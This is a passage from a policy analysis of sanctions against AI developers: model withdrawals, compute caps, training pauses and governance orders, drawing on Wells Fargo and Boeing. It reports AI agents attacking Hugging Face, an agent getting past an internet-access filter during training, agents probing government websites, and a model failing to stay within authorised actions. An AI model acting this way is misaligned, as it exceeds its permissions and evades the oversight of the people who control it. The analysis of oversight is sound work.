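Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. He relied on two legal grounds. The first was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

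A law firm writing on Mondaq accepts that a model with these hacking abilities might interest foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that to justify a licence requirement covering every foreign person in the world. The firm also doubts that using a model over the internet is an export. The department said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it does not have that power now.

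Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion, since users receive the model's answers but never see its weights or code. The export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished, machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though skilled engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The department could point to distillation, in which foreign laboratories with access to a model copy its abilities by training their own model on millions of its answers, but it is hard to see why that should count for more. The department's case seems much stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

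No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers, Spencer Fane.

### How fast the order worked, and what it cost

The order worked faster than a fine could. Anthropic had refused a request to withdraw Fable 5, but it obeyed a legal order the same evening. The models had been offline for 11 days when Legion sued, and the dispute ended eight days later. Whether a sanction would survive an appeal therefore matters less for a short hold than for a fine, because the hold harms the developer while it waits for a judge. This helps the supervisor if it is right but is unfair to the developer if the supervisor is wrong.

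Anthropic has not published how much it lost. At the rate of $400 million a month used in the earlier examples, 19 days would cost $253 million, about 84 times the highest fine under New York's RAISE Act. The real figure may be lower, because customers could go back to older models. The order also came at a bad time for the company, which had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed for a share offering. Bove suggests that investors might worry that the government could switch off Anthropic's models whenever it liked.

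The hold also affected customers. *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, by Thubron, reports Legion's claim that every day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. It is hard to know how seriously to take this claim, because Legion had used the model for only three days. A hold six months after release would have affected many more businesses and given them a better case.

A narrower order might have met the government's concern with less disruption. Anthropic's new classifier passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model. On 12 June the government could have asked for a cruder version that sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 until the company had fixed the fault. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether Anthropic could have built this within hours, but a supervisor that already knew the company's systems could have found out before issuing the order.

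It is unclear whether the hold made anyone safer. Anthropic says the models that could reproduce the demonstration included Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese line of open models. We can also learn little about weak governance from the case, because officials acted on a fault in one product and did not examine how the company was run.

### Powers written for the purpose

Since August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that a developer comply with the rules for general-purpose models, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding.

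The threat of the AI Act's 3% fine may be enough to make such a request credible. Suppose a model brings in $400 million a month, a quarter of it from Europe. If its developer has steady revenue of $65 billion a year, the maximum fine is $1.95 billion, which equals more than 19 months of the model's European revenue. Developers replace their best models more often than that. If the developer's revenue had doubled in a year, the fine would be half as large, because it is based on the previous year's revenue, but it would still equal nearly ten months of the model's European revenue. The Commission is likely to have difficulty acting quickly, since it must ask the developer to act and then go through the full procedure for a fine if the developer refuses.

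In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it considered unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the talks, which involved the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers could challenge a decision in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

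Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced a bill in July that leaves more to the companies. They would have to report incidents to the government and prepare a formal response procedure, with steps from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, according to the Hungarian news site Mandiner. Lieu criticised the Commerce Department for having to use an export law against Anthropic. A prepared procedure would make a hold faster and more precise, but a company that controls both the procedure and its use may prefer the mildest step.

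California has the most detailed proposal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill containing a shutdown requirement in 2024, then revived the idea in an order to state agencies two years later, as described by Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. It recommends letting state officials halt a model immediately if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* sets out the limits on this power:

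- Officials must use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger has passed.
- The order takes effect at once, but the developer can challenge it and ask a court to suspend it in the meantime.
- After each order, the state's emergency services office investigates what happened and updates its safety guidance.

The developer would have the first duty to contain a dangerous model, and CalMatters reports that the state could use its power if the developer refused to act. Large developers would have to prove in advance that they can shut their models down. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the newspaper Al Bayan, adds that the developers' plans would cover stopping training, disabling automated agents and restricting access, in coordination with cloud companies. Independent specialists would regularly test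 whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers.

California's procedure reverses the one in Anthropic's draft federal bill, which requires the government to persuade a judge before it can stop a model. Waiting for a judge could be fatal if a model is about to cause a disaster, but there is no good reason to act before a hearing when the danger is months away. A legislature could use both procedures, allowing immediate orders in emergencies and requiring a prior hearing in all other cases.

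The least-restrictive rule would probably have changed the Fable 5 case, because officials would have had to consider blocking cybersecurity requests before shutting off the whole model. On Anthropic's account, the evidence would not have met California's trigger for an emergency order. Managers ignoring their safety team would not meet it either, so an emergency power is a poor substitute for a capital add-on. To deal with weak governance, the supervisor needs an ordinary power to delay the next release, such as a licence condition.

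The Atlantic Council analysis proposes further limits on emergency orders against models already in public use. The government would publish its criteria, including the notice it gives and how to appeal. It would have to send Congress a written finding of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours, and each order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. Requiring ongoing harm would go too far, because the government could then issue an order only after the model had begun hurting people.

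None of the American proposals was law in late November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. California's legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority". The Senate draft, if Congress passed it, could override any law California enacts.

### A model that hospitals and banks depend on

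Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few organisations could have come to rely on it. Suppose instead that hospitals use a model to sort test results and banks use it to check payments. If the developer switches it off overnight, patients wait longer and payments fail. The supervisor has to weigh this certain harm against the harm the model might cause if it stays in use.

In this invented example, customers need 60 days to move to another model. Immediate withdrawal would cost the public $2 billion, while keeping full service during the move would cost $200 million. The supervisor could also order the developer to switch off the model's most dangerous function at once and keep the rest running for 60 days, which would cost $300 million and remove 90% of the danger. An accident would cost $10 trillion. The table gives the total expected cost to the public.

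| Chance of the accident over 60 days at full service | Full service while customers move | Dangerous function off, the rest for 60 days | Immediate withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.21 billion | $0.30 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $100.2 billion | $10.3 billion | $2 billion |

Each option is the cheapest in one row. Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely, but the supervisor may only need to know roughly which row applies. Restricting one function is cheapest over a wide range of probabilities, from about 1 in 90,000 to about 1 in 590. A supervisor can restrict a function only if the developer can switch it off separately, so the supervisor should check before release that the developer can do this.

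The supervisor can also exempt particular users, as Lutnick did on 26 June. A hospital might keep using the model to sort test results under a doctor's supervision while the general public loses access. But if a thief could steal the model or the model could act on its own, some of the danger remains as long as it is running anywhere.

Customers can make withdrawal less harmful by preparing for it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to have exit plans for outside computer services that support their critical functions. A legislature could extend this duty to hospitals and require a yearly rehearsal with a different model. Switching to an older model from the same developer would probably be quickest, although the hospital would have to check that the older model's results are acceptable.

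### A model whose weights are public

An order to delay an open model, like a licence condition, is useful mainly before release, because no order can recall copies that people have already downloaded. According to Al Bayan, the California report acknowledges that a state would struggle to disable models already running on independent servers.

The supervisor could require the developer to offer the model through its own service for a few months before publishing the weights. Outside researchers could then look for faults while the developer can still switch the model off. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic, the US and British governments and private companies had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, yet the Amazon report emerged within three days of the release. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could no longer have switched the model off by then.

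Even a long trial has limits, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards. They can leave out protections like Anthropic's classifiers, which run on the company's own servers, and can retrain the model to obey requests it was built to refuse. The tests before release should therefore measure what the model can do without its safeguards. A model that fails them should stay on the developer's servers, where a later hold would still work.

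Delaying open models hurts researchers and small companies that use them to avoid depending on a few large developers. A supervisor should not hold back a model merely because it can find software flaws if people can already download another that finds them equally well. The supervisor would need evidence that the new model adds a serious danger.

### A dangerous model used only inside the company

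A developer may use a model for months without releasing it, and laws about products may not cover that use. The competition lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the EU's AI Act. The boundary is uncertain, because the Act's preamble exempts purely internal uses only if they are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a public service might not be exempt.

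OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, showed that a company's internal use of a model can harm outsiders. OpenAI's report dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026. The company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were probably responsible. No supervisor could have ordered OpenAI to stop using the model until someone knew what it was doing.

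Faster reporting would help only partly. California's report proposes cutting the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. If the deadline ran from when the company discovered its role, the state would still not have heard about the attack until more than a week after it began. Companies may also doubt that they have to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, involving the software library RubyGems, and that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

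A supervisor with continuing access could learn more by reading the logs of what internal agents do, particularly any attempt to reach computers outside the company. Staff could also warn the supervisor, and the California report proposes extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Without this kind of information, the supervisor could not tell whether a developer had obeyed an order to stop using a model.

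Suspending internal deployment is one of the more credible sanctions if the supervisor can see how the developer uses its models internally. Customers such as hospitals and banks lose nothing, so the supervisor has less reason to back down. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year on research staff, and a new model makes them 20% more productive than the previous one did. Suspending the new model would cost $400 million a year in lost work, or about $1.1 million a day, and would also slow development of the next model. The supervisor could begin with one department and extend the order if the weakness continued. Suspending internal deployment is closer to a capital add-on than withdrawing a public model is.

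The order should let the safety team keep running the model under close control, because the team cannot find or repair a fault without testing. Managers might label ordinary research as safety work, so the supervisor should approve the list of tests and the staff who run them.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back a model in September 2026 without being ordered to. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

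This was simpler and less disruptive than the withdrawal of Fable 5, because no customer lost a service, the company trusted evidence from its own tests, and nobody had to argue about export law. It suggests that a developer will sometimes give up a release when it finds a serious fault itself. It is weaker evidence of what a developer would do in quieter times, since the Hugging Face attack had already put OpenAI under heavy pressure.

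The pressure to end a voluntary hold also grows with time. At the earlier rate of $13.3 million a day, waiting would cost more than $1 billion after about 11 weeks, and a rival's release could raise that cost. Even if a company shelves a public release, its own staff may still use the model.

A supervisor could make a company's decision to withhold a model binding while the company still agreed with it. If OpenAI offered the Commission a commitment to keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, the Commission could make that commitment legally binding under Article 93. APRA did something similar when it turned Commonwealth Bank's promises into a formal undertaking. The terms for GPT-6.1 Astra could list the tests it had to pass before release, require an independent reviewer to repeat them, and limit internal use until then.

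## Limits on computing power and training runs

A hold on one model leaves the developer free to train the next. A training restriction limits the computing power a developer may use, or stops it from starting or continuing a training run. It can take four forms.

- Cap on total computing power: the developer may use only a set amount each month, across all its projects.
- Bar on large runs: the developer may not start a run above a stated number of FLOP. Where training needs a licence, the supervisor could do this by suspending the licence.
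- Pause: the developer stops a run that is under way. Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model, so they can resume from the last copy and lose little work.
- Limit on AI-built AI: the developer may use AI systems to design or improve other AI systems only up to a set amount, or only with a person's approval.

A cap on total computing power is probably the closest match to a capital add-on. The supervisor can set it at any level and raise it in steps. It does the developer little harm at first, because the developer keeps the computers it already uses, but the harm grows each month as rivals add more. The cap affects the whole company, and the supervisor can lift it once the company has fixed the problem. Two American regulators have each limited a large company's growth in a similar way, one because of bad governance and the other because of bad manufacturing.

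### The cap on Wells Fargo's assets

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. The bank could continue its existing business, including taking deposits and making consumer loans. Its staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and other scandals had followed. According to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank had pursued growth without managing all its main risks and had no effective system for reporting serious failures to its board.

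*Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, sets out the terms of the cap on the bank's assets. The Fed measured those assets as an average over two quarters, which left room for brief increases. Wells Fargo had to write plans for a stronger board and better risk management, get them approved, carry them out, and have outside experts review the results by 30 September 2018. The cap would end once the Fed was satisfied with that review.

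Wells Fargo expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, less than 2% of its 2017 profit, according to Zee Business' *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*. It could shed some corporate deposits and trading assets to make room for its main businesses. After two and a half years, Bloomberg estimated the missed profits at about $4 billion, Banking Dive reported. Levitt's *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* put the total at roughly $36 billion by February 2025. Those two estimates imply that the cap cost about $1.6 billion a year in the early period and about $7 billion a year, a third of the bank's 2017 profit, afterwards. By comparison, ANZ's add-on costs it about 1% of its profit.

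The estimates assume that without the cap Wells Fargo would have grown as fast as its competitors, which is optimistic for a bank with so many scandals. But even a quarter of $36 billion is more than twice the $4 billion in settlements that the bank paid during the cap's first two and a half years. The cap also cost little when the bank didn't need to grow. In 2023 its chief executive, Charlie Scharf, said the cap was "not a material limitation" at the time because of the state of deposits and loan demand, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*.

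Fixing the problems took much longer than either side expected. Executives had hoped to finish in about a year, but the Fed rejected their first plan. Levitt reports that the two sides spent months agreeing on what it meant to "adopt and implement" the remedies. The Fed lifted the cap only in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025) and ended the rest of the order in March 2026 after a second outside review.

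A narrower restriction had worked much faster. In 2016 Wells Fargo twice failed a review of its "living will", a plan for winding the bank down in an emergency. The Fed barred it from certain acquisitions and from setting up international units, and within months the bank produced a plan that passed. The bank knew which document it had to fix, whereas the asset cap required it to fix how the whole company managed risk.

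The bank did change a lot, mostly after Scharf arrived in late 2019. It hired thousands of people to strengthen oversight and checked thousands of procedures for gaps. A manager looking into a customer's complaint discovered one gap after finding a heap of unopened deposit bags in a branch closet. Executives had to defend each repair before a panel that scored their work from 1 to 100, and redo whatever scored too low.

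Barr (2025), in *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, credited the bank's management, its board and strict supervision. The cap alone was evidently not enough, since Wells Fargo seems to have made little progress in its first two years. Its failures continued. In November 2024 Warren (2024), a senator who favours asset caps, wrote to the Fed with concerns about the bank's request to lift the cap, days after another regulator had ordered it to correct its controls against money laundering. The cap did frighten other banks. Citigroup's shares fell 5% after its chief executive gave a vague answer about whether it was under a secret cap.

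The Fed also had to make an exception to its cap on Wells Fargo. When the pandemic began, the bank calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion of the government's emergency loans to small businesses before reaching its limit. The Fed agreed to relax the cap for these loans, but the bank had arranged only about $120 million by the time the programme's first $349 billion ran out. A cap on an AI developer should list its exceptions from the start, such as urgent work to defend hospitals against a cyberattack.

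### The limit on Boeing's output

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused door opening, blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The aircraft was missing four key bolts, according to Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production* (2025). The FAA, the US aviation regulator, then limited Boeing's 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, the first limit of its kind.

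The FAA has since raised the limit in steps. It allowed 42 aircraft a month in October 2025 after inspecting the production lines, and in May 2026 Boeing passed the final review for 47. Before that review, Boeing tested its production system at the higher rate, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. It plans further increases of five about every six months. The FAA did not say in advance when the limit would end. Its administrator said it was moving "as fast as we can reasonably move through the process", according to American Machinist's *FAA Holding Up Boeing’s Production Rate*. The FAA also began returning Boeing's power to issue safety certificates for its own aircraft, allowing it to do so for some aircraft in alternate weeks from September 2025 (FAA, 2025).

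The limit's cost to Boeing is hard to estimate. Output in 2024 was well below the limit of 38 a month anyway, because of investigations and a strike that idled factories for almost eight weeks (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*, 2025). If we assume for illustration that Boeing could have built 42 a month in 2025 and that each aircraft brings in $50 million, the limit held back $200 million of revenue a month. Boeing has unfilled orders for more than 6,200 aircraft, so most of that revenue was delayed rather than lost.

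Boeing replaced its senior leadership and changed how it builds aircraft after the accident, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*. Chief executive Kelly Ortberg says that with the present safety and quality procedures, the plant at Renton, near Seattle, can't build the 57 aircraft a month Boeing once hoped for. The company is opening a fourth production line elsewhere instead of dropping the procedures, which is better evidence of a real change than a new policy document would be.

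Boeing kept ordering parts at the old rate while the FAA's production limit was in force, and it is now using the stock to speed up, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA approuve la cadence à 47 Boeing 737 MAX par mois* (2026). A developer under a cap could likewise keep installing chips and multiply its training on the day the cap ended. Boeing still faces physical bottlenecks, and in September 2026 slow wing production was delaying its move to a steady 47 aircraft a month, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Installed chips can start training at once, so an AI supervisor has even more reason than the FAA to raise a limit in steps and test the company's controls at each one.

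### Counting a developer's computing power

Developers use the same chips to train new models and to answer customers' questions, so a cap on all computing would hurt customers. A cap on only training and research would spare them and still cover most of a developer's computing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier. If a supervisor had frozen that spending at its mid-2025 level, Anthropic would have had about a fifth of the computing it actually used for this work a year later.

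Anthropic treats its computing as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides the pool between training, research and customers. A supervisor would have to see the division. For each site it would need the number and type of chips, the hours they ran, and a register of jobs with the purpose of each. It could then check the size of a training run:

FLOP used = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds.

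An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. A developer running 100,000 of them at 40% of that rate uses 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and finishes a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A supervisor that received quarterly reports might not learn of the run until it had ended, so it would need reports at least weekly.

The developer's own records should not be the only evidence. Others hold records that the supervisor can compare with them.

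| Who holds the records | What they show | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Each job, its purpose and the model it produced | Anything the developer leaves out |
| Cloud company | Chips rented, hours, electricity and network traffic | The content of the work, and the developer's other suppliers |
| Chip maker or leasing company | How many chips it delivered, and to whom | What the chips are doing |
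| Electricity supplier | The power each site draws | Small sites, and the type of work |

Network traffic helps to distinguish training a model from serving customers. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while customers' requests are mostly independent of one another and rise and fall during the day. The difference is less clear in reinforcement learning, where the developer adjusts a model based on the results of its attempts at tasks, because those attempts look much like ordinary use.

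Cloud companies can give a supervisor useful evidence of breaches, but they are not neutral. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. A supplier might overlook a breach that makes it money, or report one too eagerly to slow a rival. Anthropic is also moving towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly, and cloud companies will know less about these. Lenders may fill part of this gap, because those who lend billions against equipment usually want to know where it is. Four financial firms are backing a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*.

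### Hidden sites and divided runs

A developer could try to avoid the limit by training at a site the supervisor doesn't know about. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 140 megawatts with cooling, which is hard to hide from an electricity company. A cluster of 5,000 would draw only about 7 megawatts and look like any other data centre. To find it, the supervisor would have to compare the chips manufacturers sold or leased to the developer with the chips it can account for. ControlAI's proposal that data centres track their hardware and check their customers would help if the developer rented chips through a shell company.

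Random checks work well at sites the supervisor knows about. Suppose a developer secretly uses 5% of its declared chips for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine the activity of 60 chips chosen at random, they have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of picking at least one that belongs to the run. They still have to recognise what the chip is doing, and Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, and inspectors would later repeat short stretches of the declared training to see whether the fingerprints matched.

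A developer could get around a limit on training runs by splitting a run into smaller ones, which is easier than hiding it. If barred from runs above 10^26 FLOP, the developer could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and use the result as the starting point for a second and then a third run of the same size. Each run would be within the limit, but training the final model would have taken 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in total. The supervisor should therefore add up all the computing behind a model, including that used for the earlier models it started from and for any larger model that produced its training data. A register of the weights at the start and end of each run would make this possible. A cap on the developer's total computing use is harder to avoid by splitting runs, because small runs count towards it too.

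### How better methods erode a cap

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing power, so a fixed cap allows better models every year. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the same computing power C is worth

C × g^t

after t years, measured by what it could do on the day the cap began. The table shows the effect when g is three or six. The last two columns show how small a run would then produce a model that originally took 10^26 FLOP.

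| Time under the cap | Yield of the same computing power, g = 3 | Yield, g = 6 | Equivalent run, g = 3 | Equivalent run, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 3 times | 6 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 9 times | 36 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 27 times | 216 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

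A cap that lasted seven years, as Wells Fargo's did, would have almost no meaning by the end.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months in models from 2012 to 2023. That implies a g of 2.8 a year, though the paper's range of 5 to 14 months allows values from 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that g was about four. Six is a reasonable value if AI systems speed up the research, although nobody has measured it reliably.

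Progress under a cap might be slower than these estimates suggest. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the past gain they could explain came from a method that helps more as training runs get larger. A developer whose runs cannot grow would miss some of that benefit and would have less computing power for the experiments that lead to new methods.

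Efficiency gains weaken a fixed cap on computing power much more as a safety measure than as a sanction. Suppose one developer's computing power is frozen while a rival's grows fivefold in a year, roughly the growth in Anthropic's research spending. If efficiency triples for both, the frozen developer can do three times as much as before and the rival fifteen times as much. The frozen developer still falls behind by a factor of five, as it would with any efficiency gain they shared. The cap can therefore keep giving a company a reason to repair its governance, but it can't keep the company's models below a dangerous level of capability.

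To do that, the supervisor would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year if g is three, and by five-sixths if g is six. Since it can't know which is right, it would do better to test the developer's models at fixed points during training and stop a run when they reach a stated danger level. The computing limit would then mainly determine how often the supervisor has to test.

### Limits on AI that builds AI

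If automated research raised g from three to six, a two-year cap would allow 36 times the original yield instead of nine times. A limit on using AI to build AI would slow that growth. It would also be useful without a cap if automated research makes models improve faster than people can check them.

California's November report, which also proposes emergency shutdown powers, recommends letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News. In recursive self-improvement, an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. Neither the power to impose a cap nor the disclosure requirement is law.

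A developer could avoid a cap on research "without human input" by having an employee approve whatever the AI suggests. Someone who approves 400 experiments in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each. The disclosure rule relies on a figure that is easier to count and that developers can probably supply. Anthropic reported that 12% of the computing power it used for AI-driven research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. To calculate that share, the company must have measured its AI-driven research separately.

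A supervisor could therefore allow AI agents to use up to, say, 20% of a developer's research computing, and lower the share if the developer's safety team could not keep up with the results. It should exempt safety research from the limit, because managers under a cap might cut that work first. The Indian Express notes that safety work already competes with model development for computing power at Anthropic.

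### The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic chose

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, although no regulator had ordered them to. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

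OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. It stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a finished model. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

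These pauses are good evidence that a developer can interrupt its most important training without collapsing. But they had large exemptions. OpenAI's August pause covered one kind of training, and Anthropic's covered only the riskier environments. OpenAI's September pause left out less capable models, and its wording leaves unclear whether training without tools could continue. Each company also decided for itself when to stop and when it had done enough to resume. OpenAI said it would restart when it was confident that it had added sufficient safeguards. A supervisor would want someone independent to check those safeguards, as the Fed did with Wells Fargo. A company that will pause for a few weeks after an embarrassing incident may still fight a six-month pause ordered over its governance.

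### Contracts that continue during a pause

A short pause in training might cost a developer little. Anthropic has told investors that customers want more computing power than it can supply, so it could use some of the idle chips to serve them. In the first half of 2026, it earned nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing for customers. Extra capacity would probably earn less, but a two-week pause could still pay for itself. The company would lose more later, when it had no new model to sell. Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive in its draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express.

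Long contracts for computing power make longer pauses much more expensive. Anthropic plans to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, according to a Reuters report on the draft prospectus, carried by CNA. About 80% of that is non-cancellable, or payable whether or not the company uses the computers. This includes at least $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, and about $161.2 billion for leases connected with Broadcom. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay the difference. Its agreements with xAI are worth up to $84.5 billion, but it can cancel most of them with 90 days' notice.

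Spread evenly over ten years, the fixed part comes to about $113 million a day, or $10 billion for a 90-day pause in which the company could find no other use for the chips. Actual payments will vary over time, and later estimates of the total are higher. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that Anthropic's public filing in October redacted the total, and that MarketWatch estimated it at up to $807 billion by including some spending that may never happen. UA.News, citing Fortune, reports that an updated prospectus gives $895.4 billion through 2045. The figures cover different periods and kinds of commitment, so they do not show that Anthropic's fixed costs have nearly doubled.

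The article in Common Dreams argues that these commitments give Anthropic a powerful incentive against any pause, even one that its own safety researchers recommend. It proposes a public power to pause training that take-or-pay contracts could not override. Such contracts require a customer to pay for a minimum amount regardless of use. Anthropic's contracts, as reported, do not oblige it to train anything, so a supervisor could order a pause without overriding them, though Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the money.

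A legislature could require future contracts to suspend these payments during a pause. Suspending them in every pause would remove much of the pressure that a cap is meant to create and shift the cost to suppliers that had done nothing wrong. It would be better to suspend payments only when a developer stops a dangerous run itself and promptly tells the supervisor. A developer capped for bad governance would keep paying for computers that it could not use for training until it fixed its governance.

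## Orders to change how a company is governed

A governance order is a binding requirement to change a company's board, committees, controls, pay or monitoring. It specifies what the company must change, whereas a cap on computing power only gives the company a reason to repair its governance. The Federal Reserve's action against Wells Fargo combined a governance order with the asset cap.

A governance order is binding, whereas a company can ignore advice and rewrite its own promises. OpenAI has promised to review its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, at least once a year. In September 2026 the document was 17 months old, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an update by two advocacy groups that criticise the company's restructuring. In May OpenAI had published a second, narrower framework to comply with California's SB 53 and EU rules.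 The older framework covers models used inside the company, while the newer one applies largely to models used outside it. OpenAI risks a penalty under SB 53 if it breaks the newer one.

Many governance orders are negotiated. In a consent order, a company agrees to terms, usually to end a case against it, and a regulator or court can then enforce them.

A governance order is one of the easier sanctions to impose, because no customer loses a service and the supervisor can withdraw a mistaken order. But obeying costs a rich company very little, so the supervisor needs a daily penalty or a hold on releases for a company that disobeys. The main reason to doubt governance orders is that a company can obey one without really changing.

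### What an order can require

Take again the developer whose managers ignore its safety team. The supervisor could order several changes.

Independent directors neither work for the company nor do business with it, so they risk less by overruling managers. However, they often know only what managers tell them. Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black, in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), found that American companies with more independent boards did not perform better. The study measured financial results, not safety, but it gives reason not to expect much from new directors alone. An order should also give these directors their own staff, so that they rely less on managers for information.

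A board safety committee could have the power to stop a release. It should also have authority over training runs and internal deployment, because a committee that first reviews a model just before release may have missed months of use inside the company.

A safety chief who reports to the board can give it warnings that managers would prefer to withhold. Only the board should be able to dismiss this person or set their pay. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012) that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. But careful banks may have chosen this arrangement themselves, so it may do less for a company ordered to adopt it.

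The supervisor can also make the company withhold part of managers' pay until an independent reviewer confirms the repair. If 40% of a manager's $2 million yearly share award depends on that confirmation, the manager has $800,000 at stake. A founder with billions in shares would hardly notice such a loss, but it would matter more to people several levels lower, who may be the ones leaving safety warnings unanswered.

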